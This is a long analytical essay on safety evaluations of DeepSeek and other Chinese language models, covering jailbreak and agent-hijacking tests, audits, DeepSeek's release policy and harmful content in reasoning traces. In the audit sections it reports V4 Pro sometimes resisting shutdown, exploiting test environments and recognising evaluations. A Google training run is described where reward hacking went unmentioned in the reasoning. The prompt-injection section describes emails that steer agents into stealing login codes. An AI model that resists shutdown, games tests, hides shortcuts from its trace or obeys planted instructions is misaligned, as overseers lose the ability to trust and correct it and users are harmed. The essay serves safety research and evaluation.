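On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest included tests of jailbreaks, attacks on agents, and repetition of official Chinese narratives.

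According to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), CAISI ran the models from their weights on local machines, so DeepSeek's service filter did not affect the results. But the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI must have reached those three through a service.

In the table, the first row comes from NIST's summary and the other two from Ticong's account of the results.

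| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Detailed help with phishing, malware and similar under public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% |
| Hijacked agent tried to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |

NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did no better. R1-0528's rate is close to the 100 per cent Cisco reported for the original R1 eight months earlier, which suggests the May 2025 update did little to improve R1's resistance to known jailbreaks. NIST's summary gives no rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so it is unclear how many R1-0528 would have answered anyway.

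Agent hijacking targets a model that works on someone's behalf with access to email, files or a browser. CAISI describes it as putting malicious instructions into data the agent may read, so that the agent takes harmful actions its user never asked for. For example, an agent asked to summarise the morning's email might read a message telling it to forward the user's login codes. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on the user's login details.

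Hijacking harms the user, while a jailbreak is usually the work of a user who wants to do harm. A company choosing a model for its own staff should therefore worry more about the hijacking result, and a government concerned with crime should worry more about the jailbreaks. Refusal training helps somewhat with both, since a model that won't steal login codes for its user may also refuse to follow instructions in an email to steal them.

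### Filters and the gap between 94 and 8 per cent

The American companies' filters could account for part of the difference. In DeepSeek's own tests, its filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent. If CAISI had tested R1-0528 behind that filter, the model might have scored close to the American average. The 94 per cent figure applies to anyone who downloads the weights, but is a poor guide to what a user of DeepSeek's app would see.

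A separate score for gpt-oss could have separated the two effects, because anyone can run that open-weight model without OpenAI's filters. But NIST gives only one jailbreak figure for the American models together. If the 8 per cent is a plain average of all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32 per cent of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. Ticong's range would put it at 12 per cent or less. Both limits are far below 94 per cent, so if the average includes gpt-oss, filters probably do not explain the whole gap.

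In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes the Dolphin series of open models, objects that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, is "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Hartford offers no measurements, but the claim doesn't contradict CAISI's 8 per cent figure, which covers only one common technique. gpt-oss may be much weaker against others, as Deniz and colleagues' results suggest.

### Political framing and method

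The summary opens with a political statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who describes the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concludes that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation stems from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in them.

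None of this makes the 94 per cent figure wrong. Other laboratories can download the same weights and run similar attacks, and the result agrees with Cisco's test and DeepSeek's own.

Hartford complains that CAISI tested no older American models. This is a fair criticism of CAISI's conclusion, since Meta's Llama 3.1 had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. It is a weaker defence of DeepSeek, because V3.1 came out in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, and did not beat R1-0528 on security. Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, notes that CAISI also left out xAI's Grok. An evaluation that included Grok and Llama might have found a wide spread among American models, with DeepSeek near the bottom of that range.

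CAISI also did not evaluate DeepSeek's newest model. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) points out that DeepSeek had released V3.2 that same week. This was an experimental version, and the full one followed in December. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the evaluators cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested.

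Advocates of restrictions have been less careful. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" because a DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for criminal help, such as taking over webcams or running romance-investment frauds. This is probably the jailbreak result, for which Ticong gives an upper figure of 100 per cent, but the claim omits the jailbreak. One developer's models from 2025 are also thin evidence that Chinese safeguards are consistently weak.

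Several of CAISI's later publications contain results that favour Chinese models, which is some reason to trust its measurements. In its 2025 summary, CAISI stressed that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later, it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It has also published good security results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

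### What CAISI has tested since

Most of CAISI's later work on Chinese models measures what they can do, and only some of it measures whether they refuse.

| Published | Model | What CAISI measured |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | ability, cost, jailbreaks, hijacking, political answers |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | ability, political answers |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April preview) | ability, cost |
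| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ability, refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK | cyber ability, and whether safeguards stopped cyber work |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber ability |

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation included no refusal, jailbreak or hijacking tests, so it provides no evidence either way on V4's safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but for cyber ability.

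CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking only on its capabilities and its answers to political questions. It tested K3 jointly with UK AISI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or from carrying out offensive operations. K3 did not produce the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, though the network had no defenders. The institutes first published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they probably tested K3 through a host, with whatever safeguards it had there.

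CAISI has published no evaluation of a Qwen model, judging by NIST's list. One Qwen model, Qwen3-Next-80B, appears in the K2 Thinking evaluation, but only in the chart of political answers. A government test of the current Qwen models would be useful because Qwen's scores in other laboratories' tests vary so much between versions.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The fullest government test of refusals in a Chinese model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, and it tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 the same way. It tested GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus through their public services, with the companies' filters on. The comparison is again between weights alone and whole services, but this time CAISI states this plainly and explains that it aimed to match how people would actually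 use each model.

For the cyber test, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent each one plainly, then again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, chosen separately for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both ways. Choosing the most effective jailbreak simulates a determined attacker better than the MLCommons average over a fixed set of attacks, though Z.ai could have trained against these public jailbreaks. With only 30 requests, even a model that refused them all could have a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

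CAISI also scored the detail of each answer by counting how many relevant keywords from a prepared list it contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so an attacker who uses it to get past a refusal may get a less useful answer. On biology, CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

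GLM-5.2 stopped refusing when the request did not look malicious. CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns to develop a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, and it never refused. Security researchers do this work legitimately, so refusing all of it would be over-refusal, and training the model to spot bad intentions in the wording would not solve the problem. A hosted service can at least check who the customer is, but a developer loses that option once it publishes the weights.

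GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking. CAISI planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, task and type of document, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. So not every Chinese open-weight model does as poorly as DeepSeek did in 2025.

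CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Anyone with the weights can try abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. CAISI did not test abliterated models.

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

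Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they compared an open-weight model with a protected service. But the percentages are high enough that Z.ai's two weeks evidently did not produce refusals that withstand simple attacks. Fasano and colleagues also quote CAISI's September assessment, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and add that defenders can use these abilities too.

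### Concordia AI's audit of V4 Pro

Chinese organisations have done the most detailed safety testing of DeepSeek's V4 generation. In November 2026, Concordia AI published its audit of the August version of V4 Pro, which it tested with and without guardrails. The audit compared the model with the April preview, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in five risk areas.

| Risk area | Finding on V4 Pro 0813 |
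|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest model tested |
| Harmful manipulation | avoids persuading people on harmful topics much more often than the April preview, but clearly less often than the other models |
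| Loss of control | has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but sometimes resists shutdown |

The manipulation finding relates most directly to refusals. The August model had become less likely to argue for harmful positions, but was still more likely to do so than its rivals.

Concordia AI also attacked V4 Pro with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes the prompt after seeing it fail. DeepSeek's tests of R1 had used only templates fixed in advance. The adaptive attacks lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area.

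Guardrails raised scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. If the drop of 40 to 65 points is for the model without guardrails, the area with the smallest gain recovered less than half of its loss. Even if the worst-hit area had the largest gain, its score would be no higher than about 82. A hosted V4 Pro with guardrails is thus much safer than the bare model, but adaptive attacks still get through.

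Concordia AI concludes that V4 Pro with guardrails is at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models it tested, which is useful to a company choosing a model to put behind a filter. Without guardrails, the model broke safety rules much more often, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

### How far to trust the commissioned audit

DeepSeek paid for the audit but had no say over the tests or the findings, and the two sides agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. These are good terms, and some of the findings are unfavorable to DeepSeek, but the terms don't remove every incentive to be lenient. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) describes Concordia AI as a consultancy, and a consultancy hopes for more work from developers. The main reason to believe the audit's criticisms is that FAR.AI, which has no such tie, had already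 broken V4 Pro's refusals in May.

Concordia AI tested the model through an API, without access to its internals. This kind of black-box testing can measure how well refusals resist prompts, but not how quickly someone with the weights could train the refusals away. Even the scores without guardrails therefore overstate how safe a model is when a skilled attacker has its weights.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. They found many on two benchmarks, one on misbehaviour by agents and one on resistance to shutdown, and they advise caution with those results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the results may understate these problems. Concordia AI does not list the jailbreak tests among those affected, so their scores are probably less distorted. V4 Pro also sometimes looked for the answers directly or exploited weaknesses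 in the test environment, which can inflate capability scores.

### Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1-Flash

A month before the Concordia audit, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests of a newer and smaller model, the revision of V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek had released on 17 October. AsiaOne published the Reuters report on the tests as *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations through the public API and took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

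Most of the 34 evaluations test how an agent behaves, such as whether it exceeds its instructions or evades oversight, and have little to do with refusing harmful requests. Two findings are relevant to misuse. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios with access to potentially dangerous tools, but it could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. A refusal that holds for one message may fail over a long task. Cisco similarly found that attacks spread over several messages worked far better than single-message attacks. Fangcun AI warns that this model, too, often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

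Fangcun AI tested from 4 to 25 October, so the runs before the 17th must have used earlier models. All the runs took place before November, when DeepSeek began offering its app's safety functions through the API, so the results are probably closer to the behaviour of the bare weights than to that of the app.

### How DeepSeek's release policy works

DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December 2026 adopts the distinction that runs through these audits, between bare weights and a protected service. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, an article in the Beijing News, lists three questions that DeepSeek has to answer in order for every model:

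1. What can the model do?
2. Is it inclined to use that ability?
3. Can the safeguards available in this channel bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

On the third question, the same model could pass for the API and fail for download, so DeepSeek has to test candidates for open release without the service safeguards.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) names the policy's three tiers: L1 (weaker than the strongest open-weight model), L2 (level with it or better) and L3 (level with the best closed models or better). DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, regardless of overall rankings. If its next model equaled GLM-5.3 at hacking but trailed it in the other three areas, the model would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for the rest. The ethics committee would then have to approve the release of the model's weights because of its hacking ability alone.

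The committee has a chair and two deputy chairs. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when needed. According to Liu, if a release falls short of the safety standard, DeepSeek will hold it back and adjust the model.

### What the policy would and would not change

The compulsory test without safeguards is the clearest improvement. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and only months later published figures showing how much R1 depended on the filter. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would have to look at such figures before releasing the weights. The delay to GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes postpone a release briefly for safety reasons, although that delay did not fix the safeguards.

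But the policy might not have stopped the release of V4 Pro. Concordia AI found the August version less capable than the strongest open-weight models in all five of its risk areas. By that measure V4 Pro would be L1 in all five, and DeepSeek could publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment, without a committee vote. Its weakness under adaptive jailbreaks would not change the tier. Ignoring this weakness is defensible if V4 Pro adds little to what criminals can already download, but it means a developer can satisfy the policy without building refusals that resist attack.

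The tiers also move, because DeepSeek's L1 ceiling rises whenever another company publishes a more dangerous model. GLM-5.3 raised it for cyberattacks in August. The usual argument for such a relative standard is that a second model of equal ability adds little risk. This holds less well when the second model is smaller or cheaper to run, because more people can use the same ability. If several developers adopted the same rule, the least cautious of them would in effect set the limit for all.

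Testing a model with its refusals in place can also understate its ability. Turning off the service safeguards leaves the refusals in the weights, and a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on that task. DeepSeek could then put a capable model in too low a tier, and anyone who removed the refusals after release would have the model's full ability. CAISI left the trained refusals on in its own capability tests, and Concordia AI searched its logs for refused tasks to catch this problem. Neither Liu nor Zhao mentions a DeepSeek test with the refusals removed. Such a test would be the most informative addition to the policy.

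The four risk areas leave out most of what harmlessness tuning usually covers, such as scams, harassment, self-harm and discrimination. DeepSeek remains as free as before on those subjects, apart from the Chinese content rules. The policy does not affect copies of R1 or V4 that people already have.

Enforcement is up to DeepSeek. The committee members work for the company, some of them on the teams that build and sell its models, and the record that an L3 release requires is internal. Liu doubts whether companies will keep to such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. An outside audit before each release would help. Stan reports that Tencent, another Chinese developer, had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. By contrast, Concordia AI's audit of V4 Pro appeared about 15 weeks after the weights were released.

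## Harmful content in the written reasoning

Training a model to reason may weaken its refusals. Even when the model refuses, it may have already written out the harmful method in its reasoning trace. Researchers usually test for weaker refusals by comparing R1 with V3, and for harmful content in the trace by comparing the trace with the final answer.

### R1 compared with V3

DeepSeek built both models on V3-Base, but V3 answers without writing a trace. Three outside studies in 2025 gave the same prompts to both.

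*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used 200 HarmBench requests, none of them about copyright. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, judged 30 per cent of R1's responses harmful and 18 per cent of V3's. The percentages for each category imply 60 harmful responses from R1 and 36 from V3. Half of that difference comes from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave 13 harmful responses and V3 gave one. On the other 172 requests, R1 gave 47 and V3 gave 35, a difference that could be due to chance.

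Ying and colleagues, whose prompts follow the Chinese list of 31 risks, found a much larger gap. Averaged over Chinese and English, R1 gave unsafe answers to 42.3 per cent of the prompts, nearly four times V3's 11.1 per cent. The gap was 13.2 percentage points in Chinese and 49.3 in English. Their introduction gives the average gap in attack success rate as 30.4 points, which it writes as "per cent", but their results section gives 31.25, which matches their table.

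*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from a wider set of tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in all three studies.

| Test | Study | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 200 requests | *Thoughtology* | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| The same requests with jailbreaks written by R1 | *Thoughtology* | 72.5 | 66.0 |
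| Chinese risk list, both languages | Ying and colleagues | 42.3 | 11.1 |
| AIR-Bench, 5,694 prompts drawn from regulations and company policies | Zhou and colleagues | 48.4 | 61.2 |
| Help with cyberattacks, 377 prompts | Zhou and colleagues | 92.6 | 85.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code, 500 prompts | Zhou and colleagues | 50.4 | 17.8 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks, 810 prompts | Zhou and colleagues | 73.9 | 84.6 |

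R1 did worse than V3 on five of these tests and better on two, including AIR-Bench, the largest and broadest. R1 fully answered 96 per cent of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, against 98 per cent for V3, so its lead on AIR-Bench did not come from refusing everything.

Whether V3 or R1 resists jailbreaks better evidently depends on the attack. V3 did worse than R1 against the WildGuard prompts and the attacks Ying and colleagues used, but DeepSeek's own jailbreak templates got unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3.

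Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1 usually refuses a request if its trace identifies the request as harmful, and answers otherwise. V3 tends to refuse immediately or not at all. R1's reasoning sometimes identifies the danger in a disguised request. In some jailbroken responses, however, R1 mentions the danger in its trace and then continues with the task, and in others it accepts the disguise.

Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench questions that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely and had two reward models score how helpful the answers were. R1 scored higher, though reward models tend to favour the long, structured answers that it writes. In a simulated phishing exercise, in which neither model refused to attack, another model rated R1's persuasion at 3.78 out of 5 and V3's at 2.58.

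### Why the cause stays uncertain

R1 differs from V3 in more than its reasoning. DeepSeek trained it from V3-Base without V3's refusals, reused only part of V3's fine-tuning data and applied the safety reward model for only 400 steps. R1 also writes a reasoning trace, so a judge has much more text in which to find something unsafe.

*Thoughtology* calls R1's weakness unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. If that explanation is right, DeepSeek might have fixed this by training on more harmlessness questions, without changing the reasoning training.

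Ying and colleagues blame R1's exposed trace instead, but their study can't establish this because it doesn't score traces separately from the rest of the response. One observation in *Thoughtology* fits their explanation. When asked about cultural values, R1 typically wrote a trace of 500 to 700 tokens in English but often wrote none in Chinese. If R1 also skipped the trace for harmful requests in Chinese, judges would have had less unsafe text to find, which could be one reason the gap between R1 and V3 was so much smaller in Chinese. Nobody has checked whether it did, and weak refusal training in English would produce the same pattern.

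Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner test because a user can switch its reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. In the few-shot jailbreak study described earlier, switching it on lowered the share of safe answers under attack by 23.6 points. This is better evidence that reasoning can weaken a refusal than any comparison of R1 with V3, although it covers one small model and one kind of attack. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the effect of reasoning depended on the type of attack.

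R1 as released refused plain harmful requests less reliably than V3 on most tests. Reasoning probably contributed, but limited safety training could explain much of the difference.

### Scoring the trace and the answer separately

R1 puts its reasoning between two markers, so a tester can separate it from the answer and send each part to the same judge with the same instructions. If the reasoning explains a harmful method but the answer refuses, the response passes a test that scores only the answer and fails one that scores the whole response.

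Zhou and colleagues scored R1 this way on four of their benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. On WildGuard, for instance, 33.2 per cent of R1's answers were safe but only 18.9 per cent of its traces were. Even if every safe trace led to a safe answer, the other 14.3 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the safe answers, must have followed unsafe traces.

| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces | Share of safe answers that followed an unsafe trace, at least |
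|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 22% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 43% |

The traces were less safe than the answers on all four, and a distilled version of R1 showed the same pattern. The difference is small on AIR-Bench and large under jailbreaks, where an answer-only test would miss most. (The WildGuard figure for answers does not quite fit the attack success rate of 73.9 per cent that Zhou and colleagues give elsewhere, which would leave 26.1 per cent safe. The two may cover different subsets of the prompts.)

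Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of mismatch. In the more serious kind, the model works out how to fulfil the request and rejects it only at the end of the trace. When asked how to infiltrate the United Nations' networks, R1 wrote a trace that covered phishing and compromising an outside supplier, then noted that this was illegal and answered with a one-line refusal. In the milder kind, the model identifies the risk early in the trace and moves to something harmless. A request for help getting past plagiarism checkers led to a trace about honest paraphrasing and an answer about citing sources.

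The problem isn't confined to DeepSeek. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B sets out detailed methods for beating a drug test in its trace, then refuses to explain how to do it. In an example from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), the model advises against physically confronting a neighbour, but in its trace it has already considered a secluded place with fewer witnesses.

These scores probably overstate the practical danger somewhat. On several of the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues counted a text as safe only if nothing in it helped the malicious request. A model that thinks through a request before refusing will often mention a relevant fact, such as the widely known methods named in the UN trace, and this would count the same as a worked synthesis route. *HarmThoughts* (2026) gives a finer picture by labeling individual sentences as harmful, neutral or safety-preserving. It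 covers 2,017 harmful or partly harmful traces from open-weight models, including QwQ-32B.

### The trace in DeepSeek's HarmBench scores

DeepSeek's own tests also show how much harmful content R1's trace contains. The company scored R1 on HarmBench with the reasoning shown and with it hidden, in each case with and without its service filter. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer.

| | Without filter | With filter |
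|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning shown | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| V3 (no trace) | 67.0 | 96.0 |

Without the filter, hiding the reasoning raises R1's score by 23 points. If DeepSeek scored the same responses both ways, at least 23 per cent of them (92, if the test used all 400 text requests) had an acceptable answer and failed only because of the reasoning. About 40 per cent of R1's acceptable answers would then have come with reasoning that made the whole response unsafe, close to the minimum of 43 per cent for WildGuard.

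On the same benchmark, R1 is 32 points behind V3 with its reasoning shown and 9 points behind with it hidden, so more than two thirds of the gap lies in the trace. A 9-point gap would be outside the usual margin of error on 400 requests and just inside it on 200. DeepSeek's figures lend some support to Ying and colleagues' suspicion about the trace, but they also suggest that R1's answers were somewhat less safe than V3's.

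HarmBench may exaggerate the harm in written reasoning, because DeepSeek attributes R1's poor score partly to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. A model that recalls a lyric in its reasoning but only summarises the song in its answer would fail because of the reasoning. Copying lyrics matters to publishers, but most people worry about other kinds of harm.

With the filter on, hiding the reasoning still raises R1's score by 7 points, to the same level as V3's. The filter sends the model's answer to V3 for review. If it doesn't send the reasoning as well, that would explain why some harmful reasoning gets past it. On the other five public benchmarks, where R1 already scored above 90, hiding the reasoning changed the score by about a point or less.

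### Who gets to see the trace

The company that runs a hosted service can show users the whole reasoning trace, replace it with a summary or hide it. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, as *Thoughtology* notes, whereas DeepSeek showed R1's to anyone who used it. A service that hides the trace also hides any harmful content in it, so the answer-only score is the relevant one for its users.

When users download the weights, the trace is ordinary output on their own machines. A company that builds a customer product on R1 can remove the trace before the answer reaches the customer, and DeepSeek's figures suggest that this is an easy way to make the product safer. But the company's staff and anyone who runs the model at home can read everything, so the 35.0 figure applies to them. A late refusal does not prevent exposure either, because the reader already has what came before it.

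Testing only a reasoning model's answers therefore measures the safety of a hosted service with a hidden trace fairly well, but overestimates the safety of the open weights. If testers don't say which text the judge saw, readers can't tell whether the score applies to the hosted service or the open weights. *Thoughtology* was designed to examine both the responses and the reasoning, but it reports a single harm rate per model, so it is unclear how much of the difference between R1 and V3 comes from the trace.

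### Whether to train the trace

One remedy is to train the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek tried this with R1, using a safety reward model that scored the whole response, but the results were modest at best, since R1's reasoning traces were still less safe than its answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reasoning needs more safety training. *Beyond Safe Answers* presents SaLT-DPO, a method that trains the reasoning itself. Given a request to remove watermarks from copyrighted images, a model trained with another method, SafeChain, recognised the problem but still discussed strategies that might work, while the SaLT-DPO model's trace moved towards refusal and harmless alternatives. These are selected examples, and in one of the paper's examples SaLT-DPO's own output remained a concern.

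Other researchers object to any training pressure on the trace, because developers and auditors read it to find out what a model is doing. If training punishes certain sentences, the model may stop writing them without changing its behavior.

Google has published some evidence for this objection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell, by accident, on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main findings:

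- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent rise reflects real shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the traces would have seen fewer warning signs while the problem grew. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

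Anthropic has made similar mistakes to Google's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises them in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace). It argues that such accidents can mislead a developer about its own models. The developer may think bad behaviour is unintentional because the trace gives no hint of intent.

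### From shortcuts to harmful content

Google's result applies here only in part. A shortcut is in the solution and the trace is just evidence of it, so deleting the mention doesn't remove the shortcut. But instructions for making a poison are harmful in the trace itself, so a penalty that keeps them out of the trace removes them from what the user can read, whatever else the model has learned.

The incentives also differ. In Google's run, a shortcut could presumably still earn a good task score, so the model gained by keeping the shortcut and no longer mentioning it. On R1's harmlessness questions, the safety model scored the trace and answer together. A harmful answer would have scored badly even after a harmless trace, so training gave R1 little incentive to hide a harmful plan and still carry it out.

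The result does apply to what the trace reveals about the model. R1 usually discusses in its trace whether a request is harmful before refusing it. A reward model that penalizes dangerous-sounding reasoning might also discourage that discussion, and R1 could then refuse less often or without showing why. Training on the trace would also make trace-safety scores less informative, because a clean trace might reflect only the training. Nobody has shown either effect in R1, and Google's run did not test harmful requests.

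The size of the effect may not transfer either, since Google measured it in one small run. Cheng also points out that Gemini models generally control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, according to the CoTControl benchmark. A DeepSeek or Qwen model with less control over its reasoning might hide less under the same penalty.

For a hosted model, the case against training harmful content out of the reasoning trace is fairly strong, because the company can hide the trace from users, screen it for harm and still read it for signs of misbehaviour. A developer of open weights cannot hide or screen the trace once other people run the model. Training is the only safeguard for the trace that goes with the weights, and someone can train it away. But people who run an open-weight model as an agent also rely on the trace to catch shortcuts, which would be harder if a penalty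 taught the model to leave them out.

DeepSeek's approach for R1 may be a reasonable compromise. It applied the safety score only to harmlessness questions, so the model was not penalized for disclosing shortcuts in its trace on mathematics and coding tasks, where shortcuts are most likely. It is not known whether a model that learns to leave things out of its trace on harmful requests would also do so on coding tasks. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the trace included in the safety score and one without, and then measuring the harmful content in each copy's traces and the share of shortcuts that the traces don't mention.

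Redwood Research warns that if developers use a model with distorted reasoning to initialize the reasoning of later models, those models could partly inherit the distortion. DeepSeek and others have trained many smaller models on R1's reasoning traces.

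## Smaller models distilled from R1

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most people's hardware. DeepSeek therefore released six smaller models alongside it under R1's name, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They reason in R1's style but had much less safety training than R1.

### How DeepSeek made them

DeepSeek trained four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training, making two or three passes through them. It used only supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that adding reinforcement learning could have improved the models substantially, but DeepSeek mainly wanted to demonstrate distillation and left that stage to other researchers. R1 received its safety rewards during reinforcement learning, so the distilled models had no equivalent safety training.

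The distilled models could not have learned those lessons from their training data either. DeepSeek describes the examples as R1's outputs, but according to an appendix, the 600,000 or so reasoning examples came from an earlier checkpoint, saved after the first reinforcement-learning stage and before the safety reward model was introduced. Any refusals in the data must therefore be among the 200,000 or so general examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning set.

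For the six distilled models, DeepSeek reported scores in mathematics, science and coding, but no safety results.

### Which starting models had refusals to lose

Developers often publish a model in two versions, a base version with only pretraining and an "Instruct" version that also has chat and safety training. Only the Instruct version has trained refusals that distillation could weaken. In DeepSeek's list of starting models, only the one for the 70B distilled model is an Instruct version, and *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same list.

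They also tested all six models with 310 plain harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, using Llama Guard to judge the responses.

| Model | Started from | Trained refusals at the start? | Safe responses, plain | Safe responses, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | no | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 36.4% | 49.6% |
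| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | no | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | no | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | no | 50.5% | 57.2% |
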